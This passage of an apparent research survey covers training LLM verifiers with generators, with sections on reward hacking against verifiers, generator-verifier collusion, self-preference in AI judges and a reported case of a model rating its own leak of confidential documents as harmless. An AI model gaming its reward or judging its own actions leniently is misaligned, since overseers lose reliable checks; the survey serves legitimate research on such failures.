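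These scores also took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In every later round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses, and wrote a revised proof for each pair. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. A hard problem could require more than 8,000 proofs, and over half a million checks if every proof was checked 64 times.

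Shao and colleagues also compared single attempts on 91 easier problems, where their model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they graded the attempts with their own verifier, and this favours their generator because it was trained to score well with that verifier.

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) independently evaluated DeepSeekMath-V2, using Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. The model scored 57.9% on IMO-ProofBench and 60.6% on ProofBench, two sets of difficult proof problems. All these results measure the system's proofs. They suggest that its verifier was useful, but they don't show how often it accepted a faulty proof.

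### What later systems kept

Qu and colleagues showed that a generator can get similar results with a fixed verifier. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with scores from a frozen grader, GPT-OSS-20B. For each problem, the grader used a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written in advance, listing which steps earn points and which mistakes lose them.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
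|---|---|---|
| Small model after copying DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| After reinforcement learning with the frozen grader | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| With a search using about 2 million tokens per problem | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9% | 60.6% |

This isn't a clean test of whether joint training is necessary, because the small model first learned from a jointly trained one. The marking schemes also make grading much easier. They are available for training problems with known solutions, but a verifier would have to work without them on new problems.

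NVIDIA's system for IMO 2026 is a larger successor. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) made two specialised versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. They trained one to write proofs through reinforcement learning, using DeepSeek's reward without the self-assessment part. They trained the other to imitate about 415,000 generated examples, of which 57% were verifier analyses and 13% meta-verifications. They trained each version separately, starting from the original model, and didn't use DeepSeek's cycle of verifier and generator training.

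The system officially took part in the competition and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the threshold for a gold medal. It used 2.31 billion tokens and about 4,800 hours of GPU time, but needed only the first 707 million tokens and 1,464 hours to find all the proofs it submitted.

Moshkov and colleagues also measured their verifiers' errors on 300 proofs, using a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 as the standard for correctness. Each verifier judged every proof eight times.

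| Verifier | Judgments needed to accept | Faulty proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Imitation version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialised versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialised versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The team used the strict rule in the fourth row, which rejects four out of five correct proofs. Those proofs stay available for the next round of the search, whereas accepting a faulty proof ends the search for that problem. Each version also rejected faulty proofs that the other accepted. Used by itself, the imitation version accepted eight faulty proofs, and the other version rejected six of them. Adding the original model caught no more faulty proofs.

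The true rate of soundness errors is probably higher than 1.1%. During the competition, the verifier estimated the system's score at about 32 points, and so did the jury when it graded the proofs afterwards. Both gave too much credit on problems 3 and 6, where the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models miss some of the same errors.

Meta-verification has also survived in later research. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a meta-verifier rewards a 35-billion-parameter verifier for analyses that agree with those of experts. The finished system accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all accept it. It reached an F1 score of 82.1, well above GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting. (F1 is the harmonic mean of two kinds of accuracy.)

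Other successors train a single model in both roles. In *V*<sub>1</sub> (2026), the model writes several solutions to a problem and compares them in pairs, and test cases determine which are correct. Training this way improved its first attempts more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. But rewarding both roles for correctness doesn't rule out a kind of collusion, in which the generator writes trivially wrong solutions that are easy to judge. *CoVerRL* (2026) also trains both roles together, but takes its labels from a majority vote among the model's own answers.

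### Is an adversarial pairing better?

A search found no study that compares the two approaches on equal terms. Such a study would give both approaches the same starting models, problems, labels and amount of computation. It would train one verifier alongside a generator rewarded for correct solutions, and the other alongside a generator rewarded for fooling the verifier. It would then test both verifiers on natural errors from other generators and on solutions from new generators trained to fool them.

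The closest study is *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), which trains a judge to tell reference samples from generated ones and compares this with a frozen judge and with rewards from an answer key. In biomedical text generation, the frozen judge's scores kept rising while the generator's output shrank to a narrow template on the wrong subject. This didn't happen when the judge kept learning. The experiment supports updating the judge, but it doesn't test a judge that learns from correctness labels alongside the generator.

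Published scores can't settle the question either. Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained critic scored 77.7% on ProcessBench and the verifier from *RL Tango* scored 43.9, but their tasks differed. The critic judged single steps, where guessing scores 50%, while the verifier had to locate the first error in a whole solution. The critic was also trained on human step labels.

Rewarding both models for correctness is simpler, and it trains the verifier on the errors the generator naturally makes, in the proportions it makes them. But nothing directs the generator toward errors that the verifier misses. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the generator benefits when the verifier accepts a flawed proof, so it may find some of these errors by accident. If every analysis misses the flaw, however, the automatic procedure labels the proof correct.

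A generator that plants errors could help with these cases. If it starts from a proof known to be correct, and a separate check confirms that its change broke the proof, the label doesn't depend on whether the verifier can detect the error. The best design may therefore be to train mainly on natural attempts and add some planted errors, provided these resemble mistakes that generators make on their own.

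## Why does joint training fail, and what stabilises it?

Two models that learn from each other are harder to train than one model that learns from fixed data. Their updates can cycle instead of converging. The generator can learn to exploit the verifier, and the verifier can stop catching errors it used to catch. One model can also become so much stronger that the other stops learning.

### Cycling

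Training normally minimises a fixed loss function. When two models train against each other, each update to one changes the other's loss function, so updates that would reduce each model's current loss can together move the pair further from a solution.

In the smallest example, each model has a single parameter. The generator adjusts *x* to lower the product *xy*, while the judge adjusts *y* to raise it. The equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0, where neither model can improve its result by changing only its own parameter. At each step, *x* falls by 0.1*y* and *y* rises by 0.1*x*, both calculated from the values before the step.

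| Steps | *x* | *y* | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 1.17 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 1.37 |
| 100 | −1.41 | −0.85 | 1.64 |

The pair completes a lap in about 63 steps and ends it further out than it started. The algebra shows why:

(*x* − 0.1*y*)² + (*y* + 0.1*x*)² = 1.01 × (*x*² + *y*²)

The squared distance grows by 1% a step, so the distance grows by half a percent a step and by 64% in 100 steps. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that simultaneous updates diverge in such games at any fixed step size.

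Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, use this game to compare remedies:

- **Alternating updates.** The judge responds to the generator's new value instead of its old one. In the example, the distance then stays within about 3% of where it started, but the pair keeps circling.
- **Averaging.** The average of all the positions visited under alternating updates does approach the equilibrium.
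- **Extrapolation.** Both models take a trial step and work out which way they would move from there. They then return to where they were and take that move instead. The squared distance shrinks by about 1% a step, and after 100 steps the distance is down to 61% of its starting value.

A pull toward a fixed point also stabilises training. If every step shrinks both numbers by an extra 1%, simultaneous updates converge as fast as extrapolation does. Language model training often includes such a pull in the form of a penalty on the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. But the reference model is usually the starting model, not the equilibrium, so the pair would settle somewhere between the two.

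Alternating between generator and verifier updates carries over easily to language models, and *RL Tango* does this. Cai and colleagues instead update both roles in one batch, with a small KL penalty.

Extrapolation is harder to transfer to language models. Gidel and colleagues improved two standard measures of image quality by 4–6% with their methods, but *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) gives an example where extrapolation converges with exact gradients and diverges with noisy ones. Reinforcement learning for language models estimates gradients from a few sampled solutions, which introduces considerable noise. *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) restores convergence in games like the one above by making the trial step longer than the real one.

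*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) has since used extrapolation to train language models on preferences, and it outperformed the methods it was compared with. The goal of its game is a model whose responses no other model's would beat, so EGPO doesn't train a verifier. Gidel and colleagues tested averaging only on images.

### Too much training against a fixed verifier

Reward hacking can happen even when the verifier is fixed. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall when their verifier chose among more than about 400 solutions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) later measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

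"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to define the true quality of a response, because human judgments would have been too expensive. It used that model's preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a generator for a smaller model's score. True quality rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

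Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original. The gain in true quality closely followed

*d*(α − β*d*) when choosing the best of *n* responses, and

*d*(α − β log *d*) with reinforcement learning.

α and β are constants fitted to each set-up. With the first formula, quality peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed it after choosing among up to 1,000 responses, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

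Larger reward models and more training data delayed the fall in quality. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from training than a smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

For quality to fall rather than level off, some of the verifier's errors must grow as training pushes the generator toward them. The verifier's score is the true quality plus an error, and training raises the sum. If the error were only random noise that varied as much as quality does, a response scoring two points above average would, on average, be one point better, so higher scores would still mean better responses. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes training as increasing the verifier's error by moving the generator toward wrong solutions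 that the verifier scores highly.

A common defence is the KL penalty, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the standard structural bound on reward hacking. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping, limiting how far the generator moved from its starting point without improving true quality at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

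Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with methods that train a generator directly on preferences, and the formula used for reinforcement learning fitted those results too.

### Accurate on a test, unsafe as a reward

The work on overoptimisation dealt with preferences, whereas *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied mathematics. Its verifiers all check whether a final answer matches the known one. Rule-based verifiers do this with a program, and model-based verifiers use a language model. Neither kind has to judge the reasoning, so their task is much easier than the one a standalone verifier would face.

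They took 1,000 problems from each of four datasets and collected 8,000 responses. GPT-4o labelled each response, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 responses. A verifier's *precision* is the share of the responses it accepts that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of correct responses that it accepts.

The rule-based verifiers had a precision of about 99% or higher on responses from a strong reasoning model, but they rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° when the answer key has π/4. Recall was between 78% and 88% on the hardest dataset, and between 35% and 58% on a broader set of science questions. It also fell as generators got stronger, because they solved problems whose answers were more complicated.

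Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid, in which a language model gives a second opinion on any response that the rules reject. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after fine-tuning it on about 20,000 verification examples. The table shows each verifier's average precision and recall on the four datasets. It also shows the best average accuracy that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator reached on six mathematics tests after training with each verifier. The generator's accuracy before training was 41.0%.

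| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Generator's accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 99% | 93% | 55.0% | not seen |
| Rules and the original model | 98% | 96% | 57.3% | not seen |
| Rules and the fine-tuned model | 98% | 97% | 55.6% | after about 450 iterations |

Fine-tuning slightly improved the verifier's performance on the test but made it a worse source of rewards. After about 450 iterations, its rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same generator fell steeply. The generator had learned to produce responses that the verifier accepted although they contained no real answer. In a run on science questions, the generator's best score was 35.9%, slightly below the 36.4% it had before training.

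A fixed test can miss verifier errors that training will exploit, because it contains only responses that generators normally write. Suppose a verifier always accepts a kind of wrong response that appears once in 10,000 attempts. This hardly affects its measured precision. During training, though, the generator will eventually produce such a response on a problem it otherwise fails. If that is the only response in a group of eight to earn a reward, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. The generator then produces this kind of response more often, and it soon becomes common.

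Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers on wrong answers designed to fool them. Every generative verifier they tried had weaknesses, including the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had caused no trouble in training. They suspect that their generator was too weak to find that model's faults. Larger models were generally harder to fool, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics still accepted 12.0% of these answers on average, compared with 1.2% for a general model of the same size.

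Verifiers that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning did much better. Huang and colleagues trained a generator with one of these, a 3-billion-parameter model called xVerify, and xVerify's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. They think written reasoning gives a misleading response more chances to influence the verdict. This counts against generative verifiers, which Zhang and colleagues found more accurate. But xVerify also had different training data, so the format may not fully explain the difference. Fine-tuning is not always harmful either, since another fine-tuned generative verifier raised the generator's accuracy above the rules-only result on both mathematics and science.

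The other main remedy is to update the verifier during training. Chi and colleagues found that this prevented the drift they saw with a frozen discriminator. *Cooper* (2025) trains a generator and a reward model together. It combines the precision of rule-based rewards with the flexibility of a learned model, and reports better results than with either alone.

Updating the verifier helps only if the new labels expose its errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies a verifier that checks only part of each answer, so correct answers and hacks earn the same reward. The verifier's scores can't separate the two, however long training goes on. The paper proposes auditing some answers for actual correctness. Such audits would also reveal the most useful warning sign of reward hacking, which is that rewards rise without solutions getting better.

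### Forgetting old errors

As a generator improves, it stops making some of its earlier errors. Those errors then disappear from the verifier's training data, and further training can overwrite what the verifier had learned about them. The verifier may judge the current generator's solutions accurately but fail on older ones it used to judge correctly. This would be especially bad for a standalone verifier, since other generators may still make the old errors.

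Forgetting also makes cycling more likely, as Cai and colleagues saw when they removed the replay buffer from RARO. The buffer stores old answers without the critic's verdicts, so the critic has to judge them again.

A buffer can become less effective at preventing forgetting as training goes on. Suppose that half of the verifier's examples come from a buffer that samples evenly from all past steps, and that the generator used a certain trick only during 50 steps. After 1,000 steps, the trick appears in at most 2.5% of the verifier's examples, and after 10,000 steps in at most 0.25%. It would probably help to replay old errors more often when the verifier starts to miss them. Developers can detect this by saving solutions from every stage of training and regularly retesting the verifier on each set. Retraining the verifier in every round on all the solutions so far, as Kirchner and colleagues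 did, makes forgetting less likely but takes more compute.

### One model gets too far ahead

Image GANs have a version of this problem early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the generator's images. The original GAN objective trains the generator to lower log(1 − *D*), where *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real. If *D* is 0.1%, the generator gets almost no signal to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to raise log *D* instead. This increases the size of the slope at the discriminator's raw output, before conversion to a probability, from 0.001 to 0.999, which makes the signal about a thousand times stronger.

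This remedy doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group. If the scores are graded, dividing by their standard deviation already magnifies small differences, so scores of 0.001 and 0.002 have the same effect as scores of 0.1 and 0.2. If the verifier rejects every solution in a group, there is no difference to magnify. A rising share of groups whose rewards are all equal is therefore a good sign of imbalance.

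The verifier can also fall behind the generator, and it may then settle on a safe but useless verdict. In *RL Tango*, the verifier labelled every solution "incorrect" until Zha and colleagues gave more weight to the rarer kind of solution. A verifier that earns partial credit for scores close to the truth can also settle on a middling score for every solution. *V*<sub>1</sub> prevents this by rewarding only scores near 0 or 1.

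Joint training can succeed even when the critic is often undecided. In RARO's successful runs, the critic declared a tie about 70% of the time after the first 150 steps, and the generator kept improving. Training stalled only when the critic declared a tie every time.

The balance between the models may not need to be set precisely. Cai and colleagues varied the generator's share of the training objective on poetry from a third to four-fifths. The validation score was between 66.2 and 68.8 at the two lower settings and fell to 64.0 at the highest. Chi and colleagues found that it also helps to start the models at similar strength, which they did by first training both on the teacher's answers.

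### Evidence for the remedies

Some of these remedies are supported by an *ablation*, which means removing one part of a method and repeating the training. Others were only part of a system that worked. Most of the ablations measured the generator, so they show that a remedy kept training useful, not that it produced a more accurate verifier.

| Failure | Sign to watch for | Remedy | Study | Evidence |
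|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling and forgetting | Rewards swing widely, and old errors get through again | Replay buffer | Cai and colleagues | Ablation: accuracy 41.3% with it, 35.4% without |
| Reward hacking | Rewards rise but audited accuracy doesn't | Keep updating the judge | Chi and colleagues | Ablation: hacking after about 300 steps with a frozen judge |
| Imbalance | The critic always declares a tie | Have the critic write out its reasoning | Cai and colleagues | Ablation: accuracy 41.3% with it, 35.9% without |
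| Imbalance | The judge wins easily from the start | Train both models on the teacher's answers first | Chi and colleagues | Ablation: lower scores when either model skipped this |
| Cycling | Both models keep changing without improving | Extrapolation | Gidel and colleagues | Proof for simple games and tests on images |
| Reward hacking | Rewards rise but audited accuracy doesn't | A verifier that gives its verdict directly | Huang and colleagues | Comparison of different models, not an ablation |
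| Reward hacking | The generator drifts far from its starting point | KL penalty | Cai and colleagues | Adopted; no better than stopping early for Gao and colleagues |
| Forgetting | The verifier fails on solutions from earlier rounds | Retrain on solutions from all rounds | Kirchner and colleagues | Adopted |
| Imbalance | The verifier rejects everything | Give more weight to the rarer kind of solution | *RL Tango* | Adopted after a collapse |
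| Imbalance | Every score is close to the middle | Reward only confident scores | *V*<sub>1</sub> | Adopted |

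## Should the verifier be a separate model?

Some of the systems described so far don't produce a standalone verifier. RARO uses one model in both roles, and DeepSeekMath-V2's final generator also serves as a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues kept their generator and verifier separate in 2021 so that they could stop training the generator before it overfitted, but they thought one model could in principle do both.

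Using one model as both generator and verifier is simpler than running two, and practice at checking might make it better at solving. The main worry is that the model will accept its own mistakes, because whatever led it to write a false step may also lead it to approve that step. A separate verifier could be the same model in a new conversation, a separately trained copy, or a model from another developer, and how well it avoids this problem depends on which of these it is.

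### Reusing the data from reinforcement learning

RLVR produces a great many solutions marked right or wrong, and they normally serve only to improve the generator. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, use them a second time. In their method, RL<sup>V</sup>, the model that wrote the solutions also learns to judge them, with "Yes" or "No" verdicts like those in *Generative Verifiers*. Training makes this quantity as large as possible:

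*J*<sub>RL</sub> + λ*J*<sub>verify</sub>

*J*<sub>RL</sub> is the usual reinforcement learning objective. *J*<sub>verify</sub> is the average log probability the model gives to the correct verdict, over equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The weight λ sets how much verification counts.

After training, the model writes many solutions to a problem and scores each one. It adds up the scores of the solutions that share a final answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. Suppose three attempts at the Jeff and Brad problem give $100, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and two give $80, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. A majority vote would choose $100, but the weighted vote chooses $80 by 1.7 to 0.5.

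Sareen and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way with one that was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and then judged its own solutions. With 512 solutions per problem, RL<sup>V</sup> was 4% more accurate on problems from MATH and over 10% more accurate on graduate-level physics questions. It could match the other model's accuracy on MATH with as little as a thirty-second of the computation. The comparison favors RL<sup>V</sup> because the other model was not trained to check solutions and gave its verdicts without writing out any reasoning.

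The two jobs can also conflict. With GRPO, raising λ increased the share of correct verdicts from about 50% to 80%, but the generator's single-attempt accuracy fell from about 54% to 35%. With Leave-One-Out PPO, a related algorithm, the verdicts improved just as much, and the generator did best at λ = 1, where the verdicts were also good. So the conflict isn't inevitable, but a developer who uses one model for both jobs may have to accept a worse generator to get the best possible verifier.

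### Training a model only on its verdicts

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* tests what happens when a model gets no reward for solving problems. At each step, the model writes solutions to a batch of problems, and a program checks the answers against an answer key. The model then judges a selection of its own solutions, half right and half wrong, and gets a reward for each correct verdict. The selection leaves out problems that the model never solved.

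The table compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and with a schedule that alternates between solving and checking. Accuracy is the average across six mathematics tests.

| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Rewarded for solving | Rewarded for checking | Alternating | Tokens per solution, solving | Tokens per solution, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
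| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to check solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and their solutions were shorter. But training to solve may have been easy to match here, since with majority voting it raised the smallest model's score on MATH-500 only from 52.2% to 54.2%. The largest model also scored lower on AIME 2025 after training to check (11.7%) than after training to solve (18.1%).

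The models could also check another model's work. Practice at checking raised the smallest model's accuracy at judging solutions by a distilled DeepSeek model from 45.6% to 62.3%, whereas practice at solving raised it only to 46.0%. For the largest model, though, practice at solving worked nearly as well as practice at checking (68.8% against 69.5%). The advantage of practice at checking may therefore shrink as models get bigger, but the study didn't test models above 7 billion parameters.

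### Comparing solutions in pairs

A model that scores its own solutions one at a time often gives most of them top marks. *V*<sub>1</sub> (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem for which a Qwen model wrote 16 solutions. The model rated 12 of them 10/10, though only four were correct.

Their method shows the model two of its solutions together and has it rate both from 1 to 10. If the model overrates all its own work by the same amount, the comparison cancels this out. Comparing every pair among 16 solutions would take 120 comparisons, so the method first makes sure that each solution has met a few others, then matches those with similar standings, as in a Swiss chess tournament. A solution's standing is

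μ = (sum of *w* × *v*) / (sum of *w*)

*v* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The weight *w* is the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, with a small minimum so that ties still count. A solution that wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 5 to 6 gets weights of 0.67 and 0.11, so its standing is 0.86, compared with a plain win rate of 0.5.

Comparing 16 solutions per problem in a tournament, instead of scoring each separately, raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, from 66.1% to 73.3%. On 300 real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 26.3% with its first attempt, 28.3% when it scored eight attempts separately and 33.3% when it compared them. But like RARO's tournament, this one can't show that all the attempts are wrong.

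Singh and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve problems and compare solutions at the same time. For a fair test, they gave each method eight outputs per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning used all eight for solutions, while the combined method used four for solutions and four for comparisons. The combined method's first attempts still scored 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher on three programming tests. The method also worked better when the model compared its latest solutions than when it compared solutions written before training. This is a reason to train a verifier alongside its generator, whether or not they share weights.

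### Are models lenient with their own work?

A model may prefer its own solutions because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measures of self-preference mixed bias with real differences in quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated the two using tasks with known answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but mostly because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference was concentrated on questions the judge was bad at answering, which are also where a user most needs a verifier. The bias shrank when the judge wrote out longer reasoning before its verdict.

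The most careful measurement of leniency is in *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which had six open models judge wrong answers to questions about scans and other medical images. The judge saw each answer in a fresh conversation and wasn't told which model had written it. After adjusting for how readily each judge accepts answers and how hard each model's errors are to spot, all six judges had higher odds of accepting their own errors, at 2.3 to 8.5 times the odds for other models' errors. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

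Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much, because it repeated the same error, or a compatible one, 79% of the time. Jin and colleagues got better results by turning the disagreement between two possible answers into a narrow question about the image, which the model then answered without seeing either answer. This reduced wrong acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best re-solving method. The same weights can catch more errors when the check differs enough from the original task. Checking an image question is unusually close to answering it, so the model may be less lenient when checking mathematics.

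Some of a model's leniency toward its own work comes from judging it in the same conversation, not from the model's weights. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026), models wrote fixes for software bugs and then rated them. When a model rated its fixes in a new conversation, a working fix got a higher rating than a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model gave the rating later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote the fix and the rating in one response. Giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently help.

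Telling the model that it had written the fix had little effect by itself. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another model's. With the labels hidden, the judges showed no overall preference for their own work once two that barely distinguished good work from bad were excluded. It seems sensible to have the verifier work in a new conversation and not to tell it who wrote the solution, neither of which requires a second model.

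### Does a verifier from another family catch more?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, with each model acting as both generator and verifier. They measured *verifier gain*, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. If a generator is right 20% of the time and 69% of the solutions a verifier accepts are correct, the gain is 49 points.

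Gains from verification were smallest when models checked their own solutions, larger when they checked those of other models in the same family, and largest when they checked those of a different family. Verifiers accepted more wrong solutions the more closely the generator's solutions resembled their own. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues think this is because these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by older families.

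These averages exaggerate the benefit of changing families, because a strong model that checks other families' work is mostly checking weaker generators, which have more room for improvement and perhaps more obvious errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) controlled for accuracy and still found that all nine judges favoured models similar to themselves. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

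A direct test of mixed reviewers was less conclusive. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by another developer's model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the other model may simply have been a better reviewer. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The study was small, and its single author had to exclude some records of doubtful origin.

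Using a verifier from a different developer doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Two related Llama models picked the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models in general.

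This matters most when the verifier serves as oversight, for example by deciding whether an AI agent may carry out an action. In one of Khullar and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Developers who test such a verifier on a fixed set of other models' actions won't see this difference.

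They can at least measure how independent two models are. Goel and colleagues build on a simple formula:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account. By this measure, leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, so independent verifiers may get harder to find.

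### What a smaller verifier saves

Suppose an 8-billion-parameter generator makes 64 attempts at a problem, each 2,000 tokens long. A generative verifier reads each attempt once and writes a 1,000-token check of it. Reading or writing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and each parameter takes two bytes of memory. The table compares a verifier the same size as the generator with one an eighth as large, and ignores the problem text, which is short.

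| | 8-billion-parameter verifier | 1-billion-parameter verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 64 attempts (quadrillion operations) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Checking them (quadrillion operations) | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Total (quadrillion operations) | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Memory for the weights | 16 GB if shared with the generator, 32 GB if separate | 18 GB |

The smaller verifier cuts the total computation by slightly more than half. For the same total as with the larger verifier, the generator could make 134 attempts instead of 64, or the smaller verifier could check each of the 64 attempts eight times.

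The saving is worthwhile only if the smaller verifier is accurate enough. Suppose that 20% of solutions are correct and both verifiers accept 90% of those. If the larger verifier accepts 10% of wrong solutions and the smaller one accepts 20%, switching to the smaller one lowers the share of accepted solutions that are correct from 69% to 53%. Wu and Raghunathan's results suggest that a trained verifier half the generator's size can be nearly as good as one of the same size, but they didn't test one as small as an eighth of the generator's size.

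A single model can save further computation by keeping the intermediate results from writing its solution. It then needs to process only a few extra tokens to answer "Is this solution correct?" This suits RL<sup>V</sup>, whose verdicts are short. But the model would then judge its solution in the same conversation where it wrote it, which is where Khullar and colleagues found the most leniency. Training on labelled solutions may correct for this, but Sareen and colleagues didn't compare judging in the same conversation with judging in a separate one.

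### Separate weights or separate training?

Sareen and colleagues also trained a separate verifier on the solutions recorded during the same reinforcement learning run, and it was about as accurate as the model that did both jobs. With the same data, separate weights added little accuracy, at least for a small model that gave one-word verdicts. Most of the improvement over an untrained judge came from training on labelled solutions. Similarly, using separate models for the generator and critic didn't improve accuracy in RARO.

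A verifier also doesn't seem to need separate weights to be reused with another generator. When the RL<sup>V</sup> model checked solutions by the original Qwen model, from before reinforcement learning, its weighted vote was 5% more accurate than a majority vote. However, the generator in that test was closely related to the verifier and much weaker.

| Benefit | What provides it | Does it need separate weights? |
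|---|---|---|
| Less leniency toward a solution the model has just written | A new conversation | No |
| More accurate verdicts | Training on labelled solutions | Not in Sareen and colleagues' test |
| Different errors from the generator's | A different origin | Yes, but separate weights alone probably aren't enough |
| Cheaper checks | A smaller model | Yes |
| Better checking at no cost to solving | Training that leaves the generator alone | Yes |
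| Stable verdicts while the generator keeps training | A frozen verifier | Yes, though a saved copy of the generator would do |

The third row is a problem for many of the paired systems, because their verifiers started as copies of the generator or as closely related models. Such a verifier has its own weights but probably still shares many of the generator's errors. A developer who wants a more independent verifier would do better to start from a different model family and train on solutions from several generators. Models from different companies can still make the same errors, though, as when NVIDIA's verifier and its jury of other companies' models overrated the same two olympiad proofs.

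## Does a verifier trained in one domain work in another?

Developers have trained most verifiers on mathematics, because labels are easiest to get there. A foundation-level verifier would also have to judge reasoning in biology, law and medicine. Unless what it learns from mathematics carries over to those fields, someone will have to label solutions in each of them.

A verifier can face four kinds of change, and success with one is only weak evidence about the others.

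| What changes | Example | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The generator | A verifier trained on Qwen's solutions checks Claude's | Few errors on solutions from a model that supplied none of the training data |
| The difficulty | A verifier trained on school problems checks olympiad problems | Nearly as few errors as a verifier trained on the harder problems |
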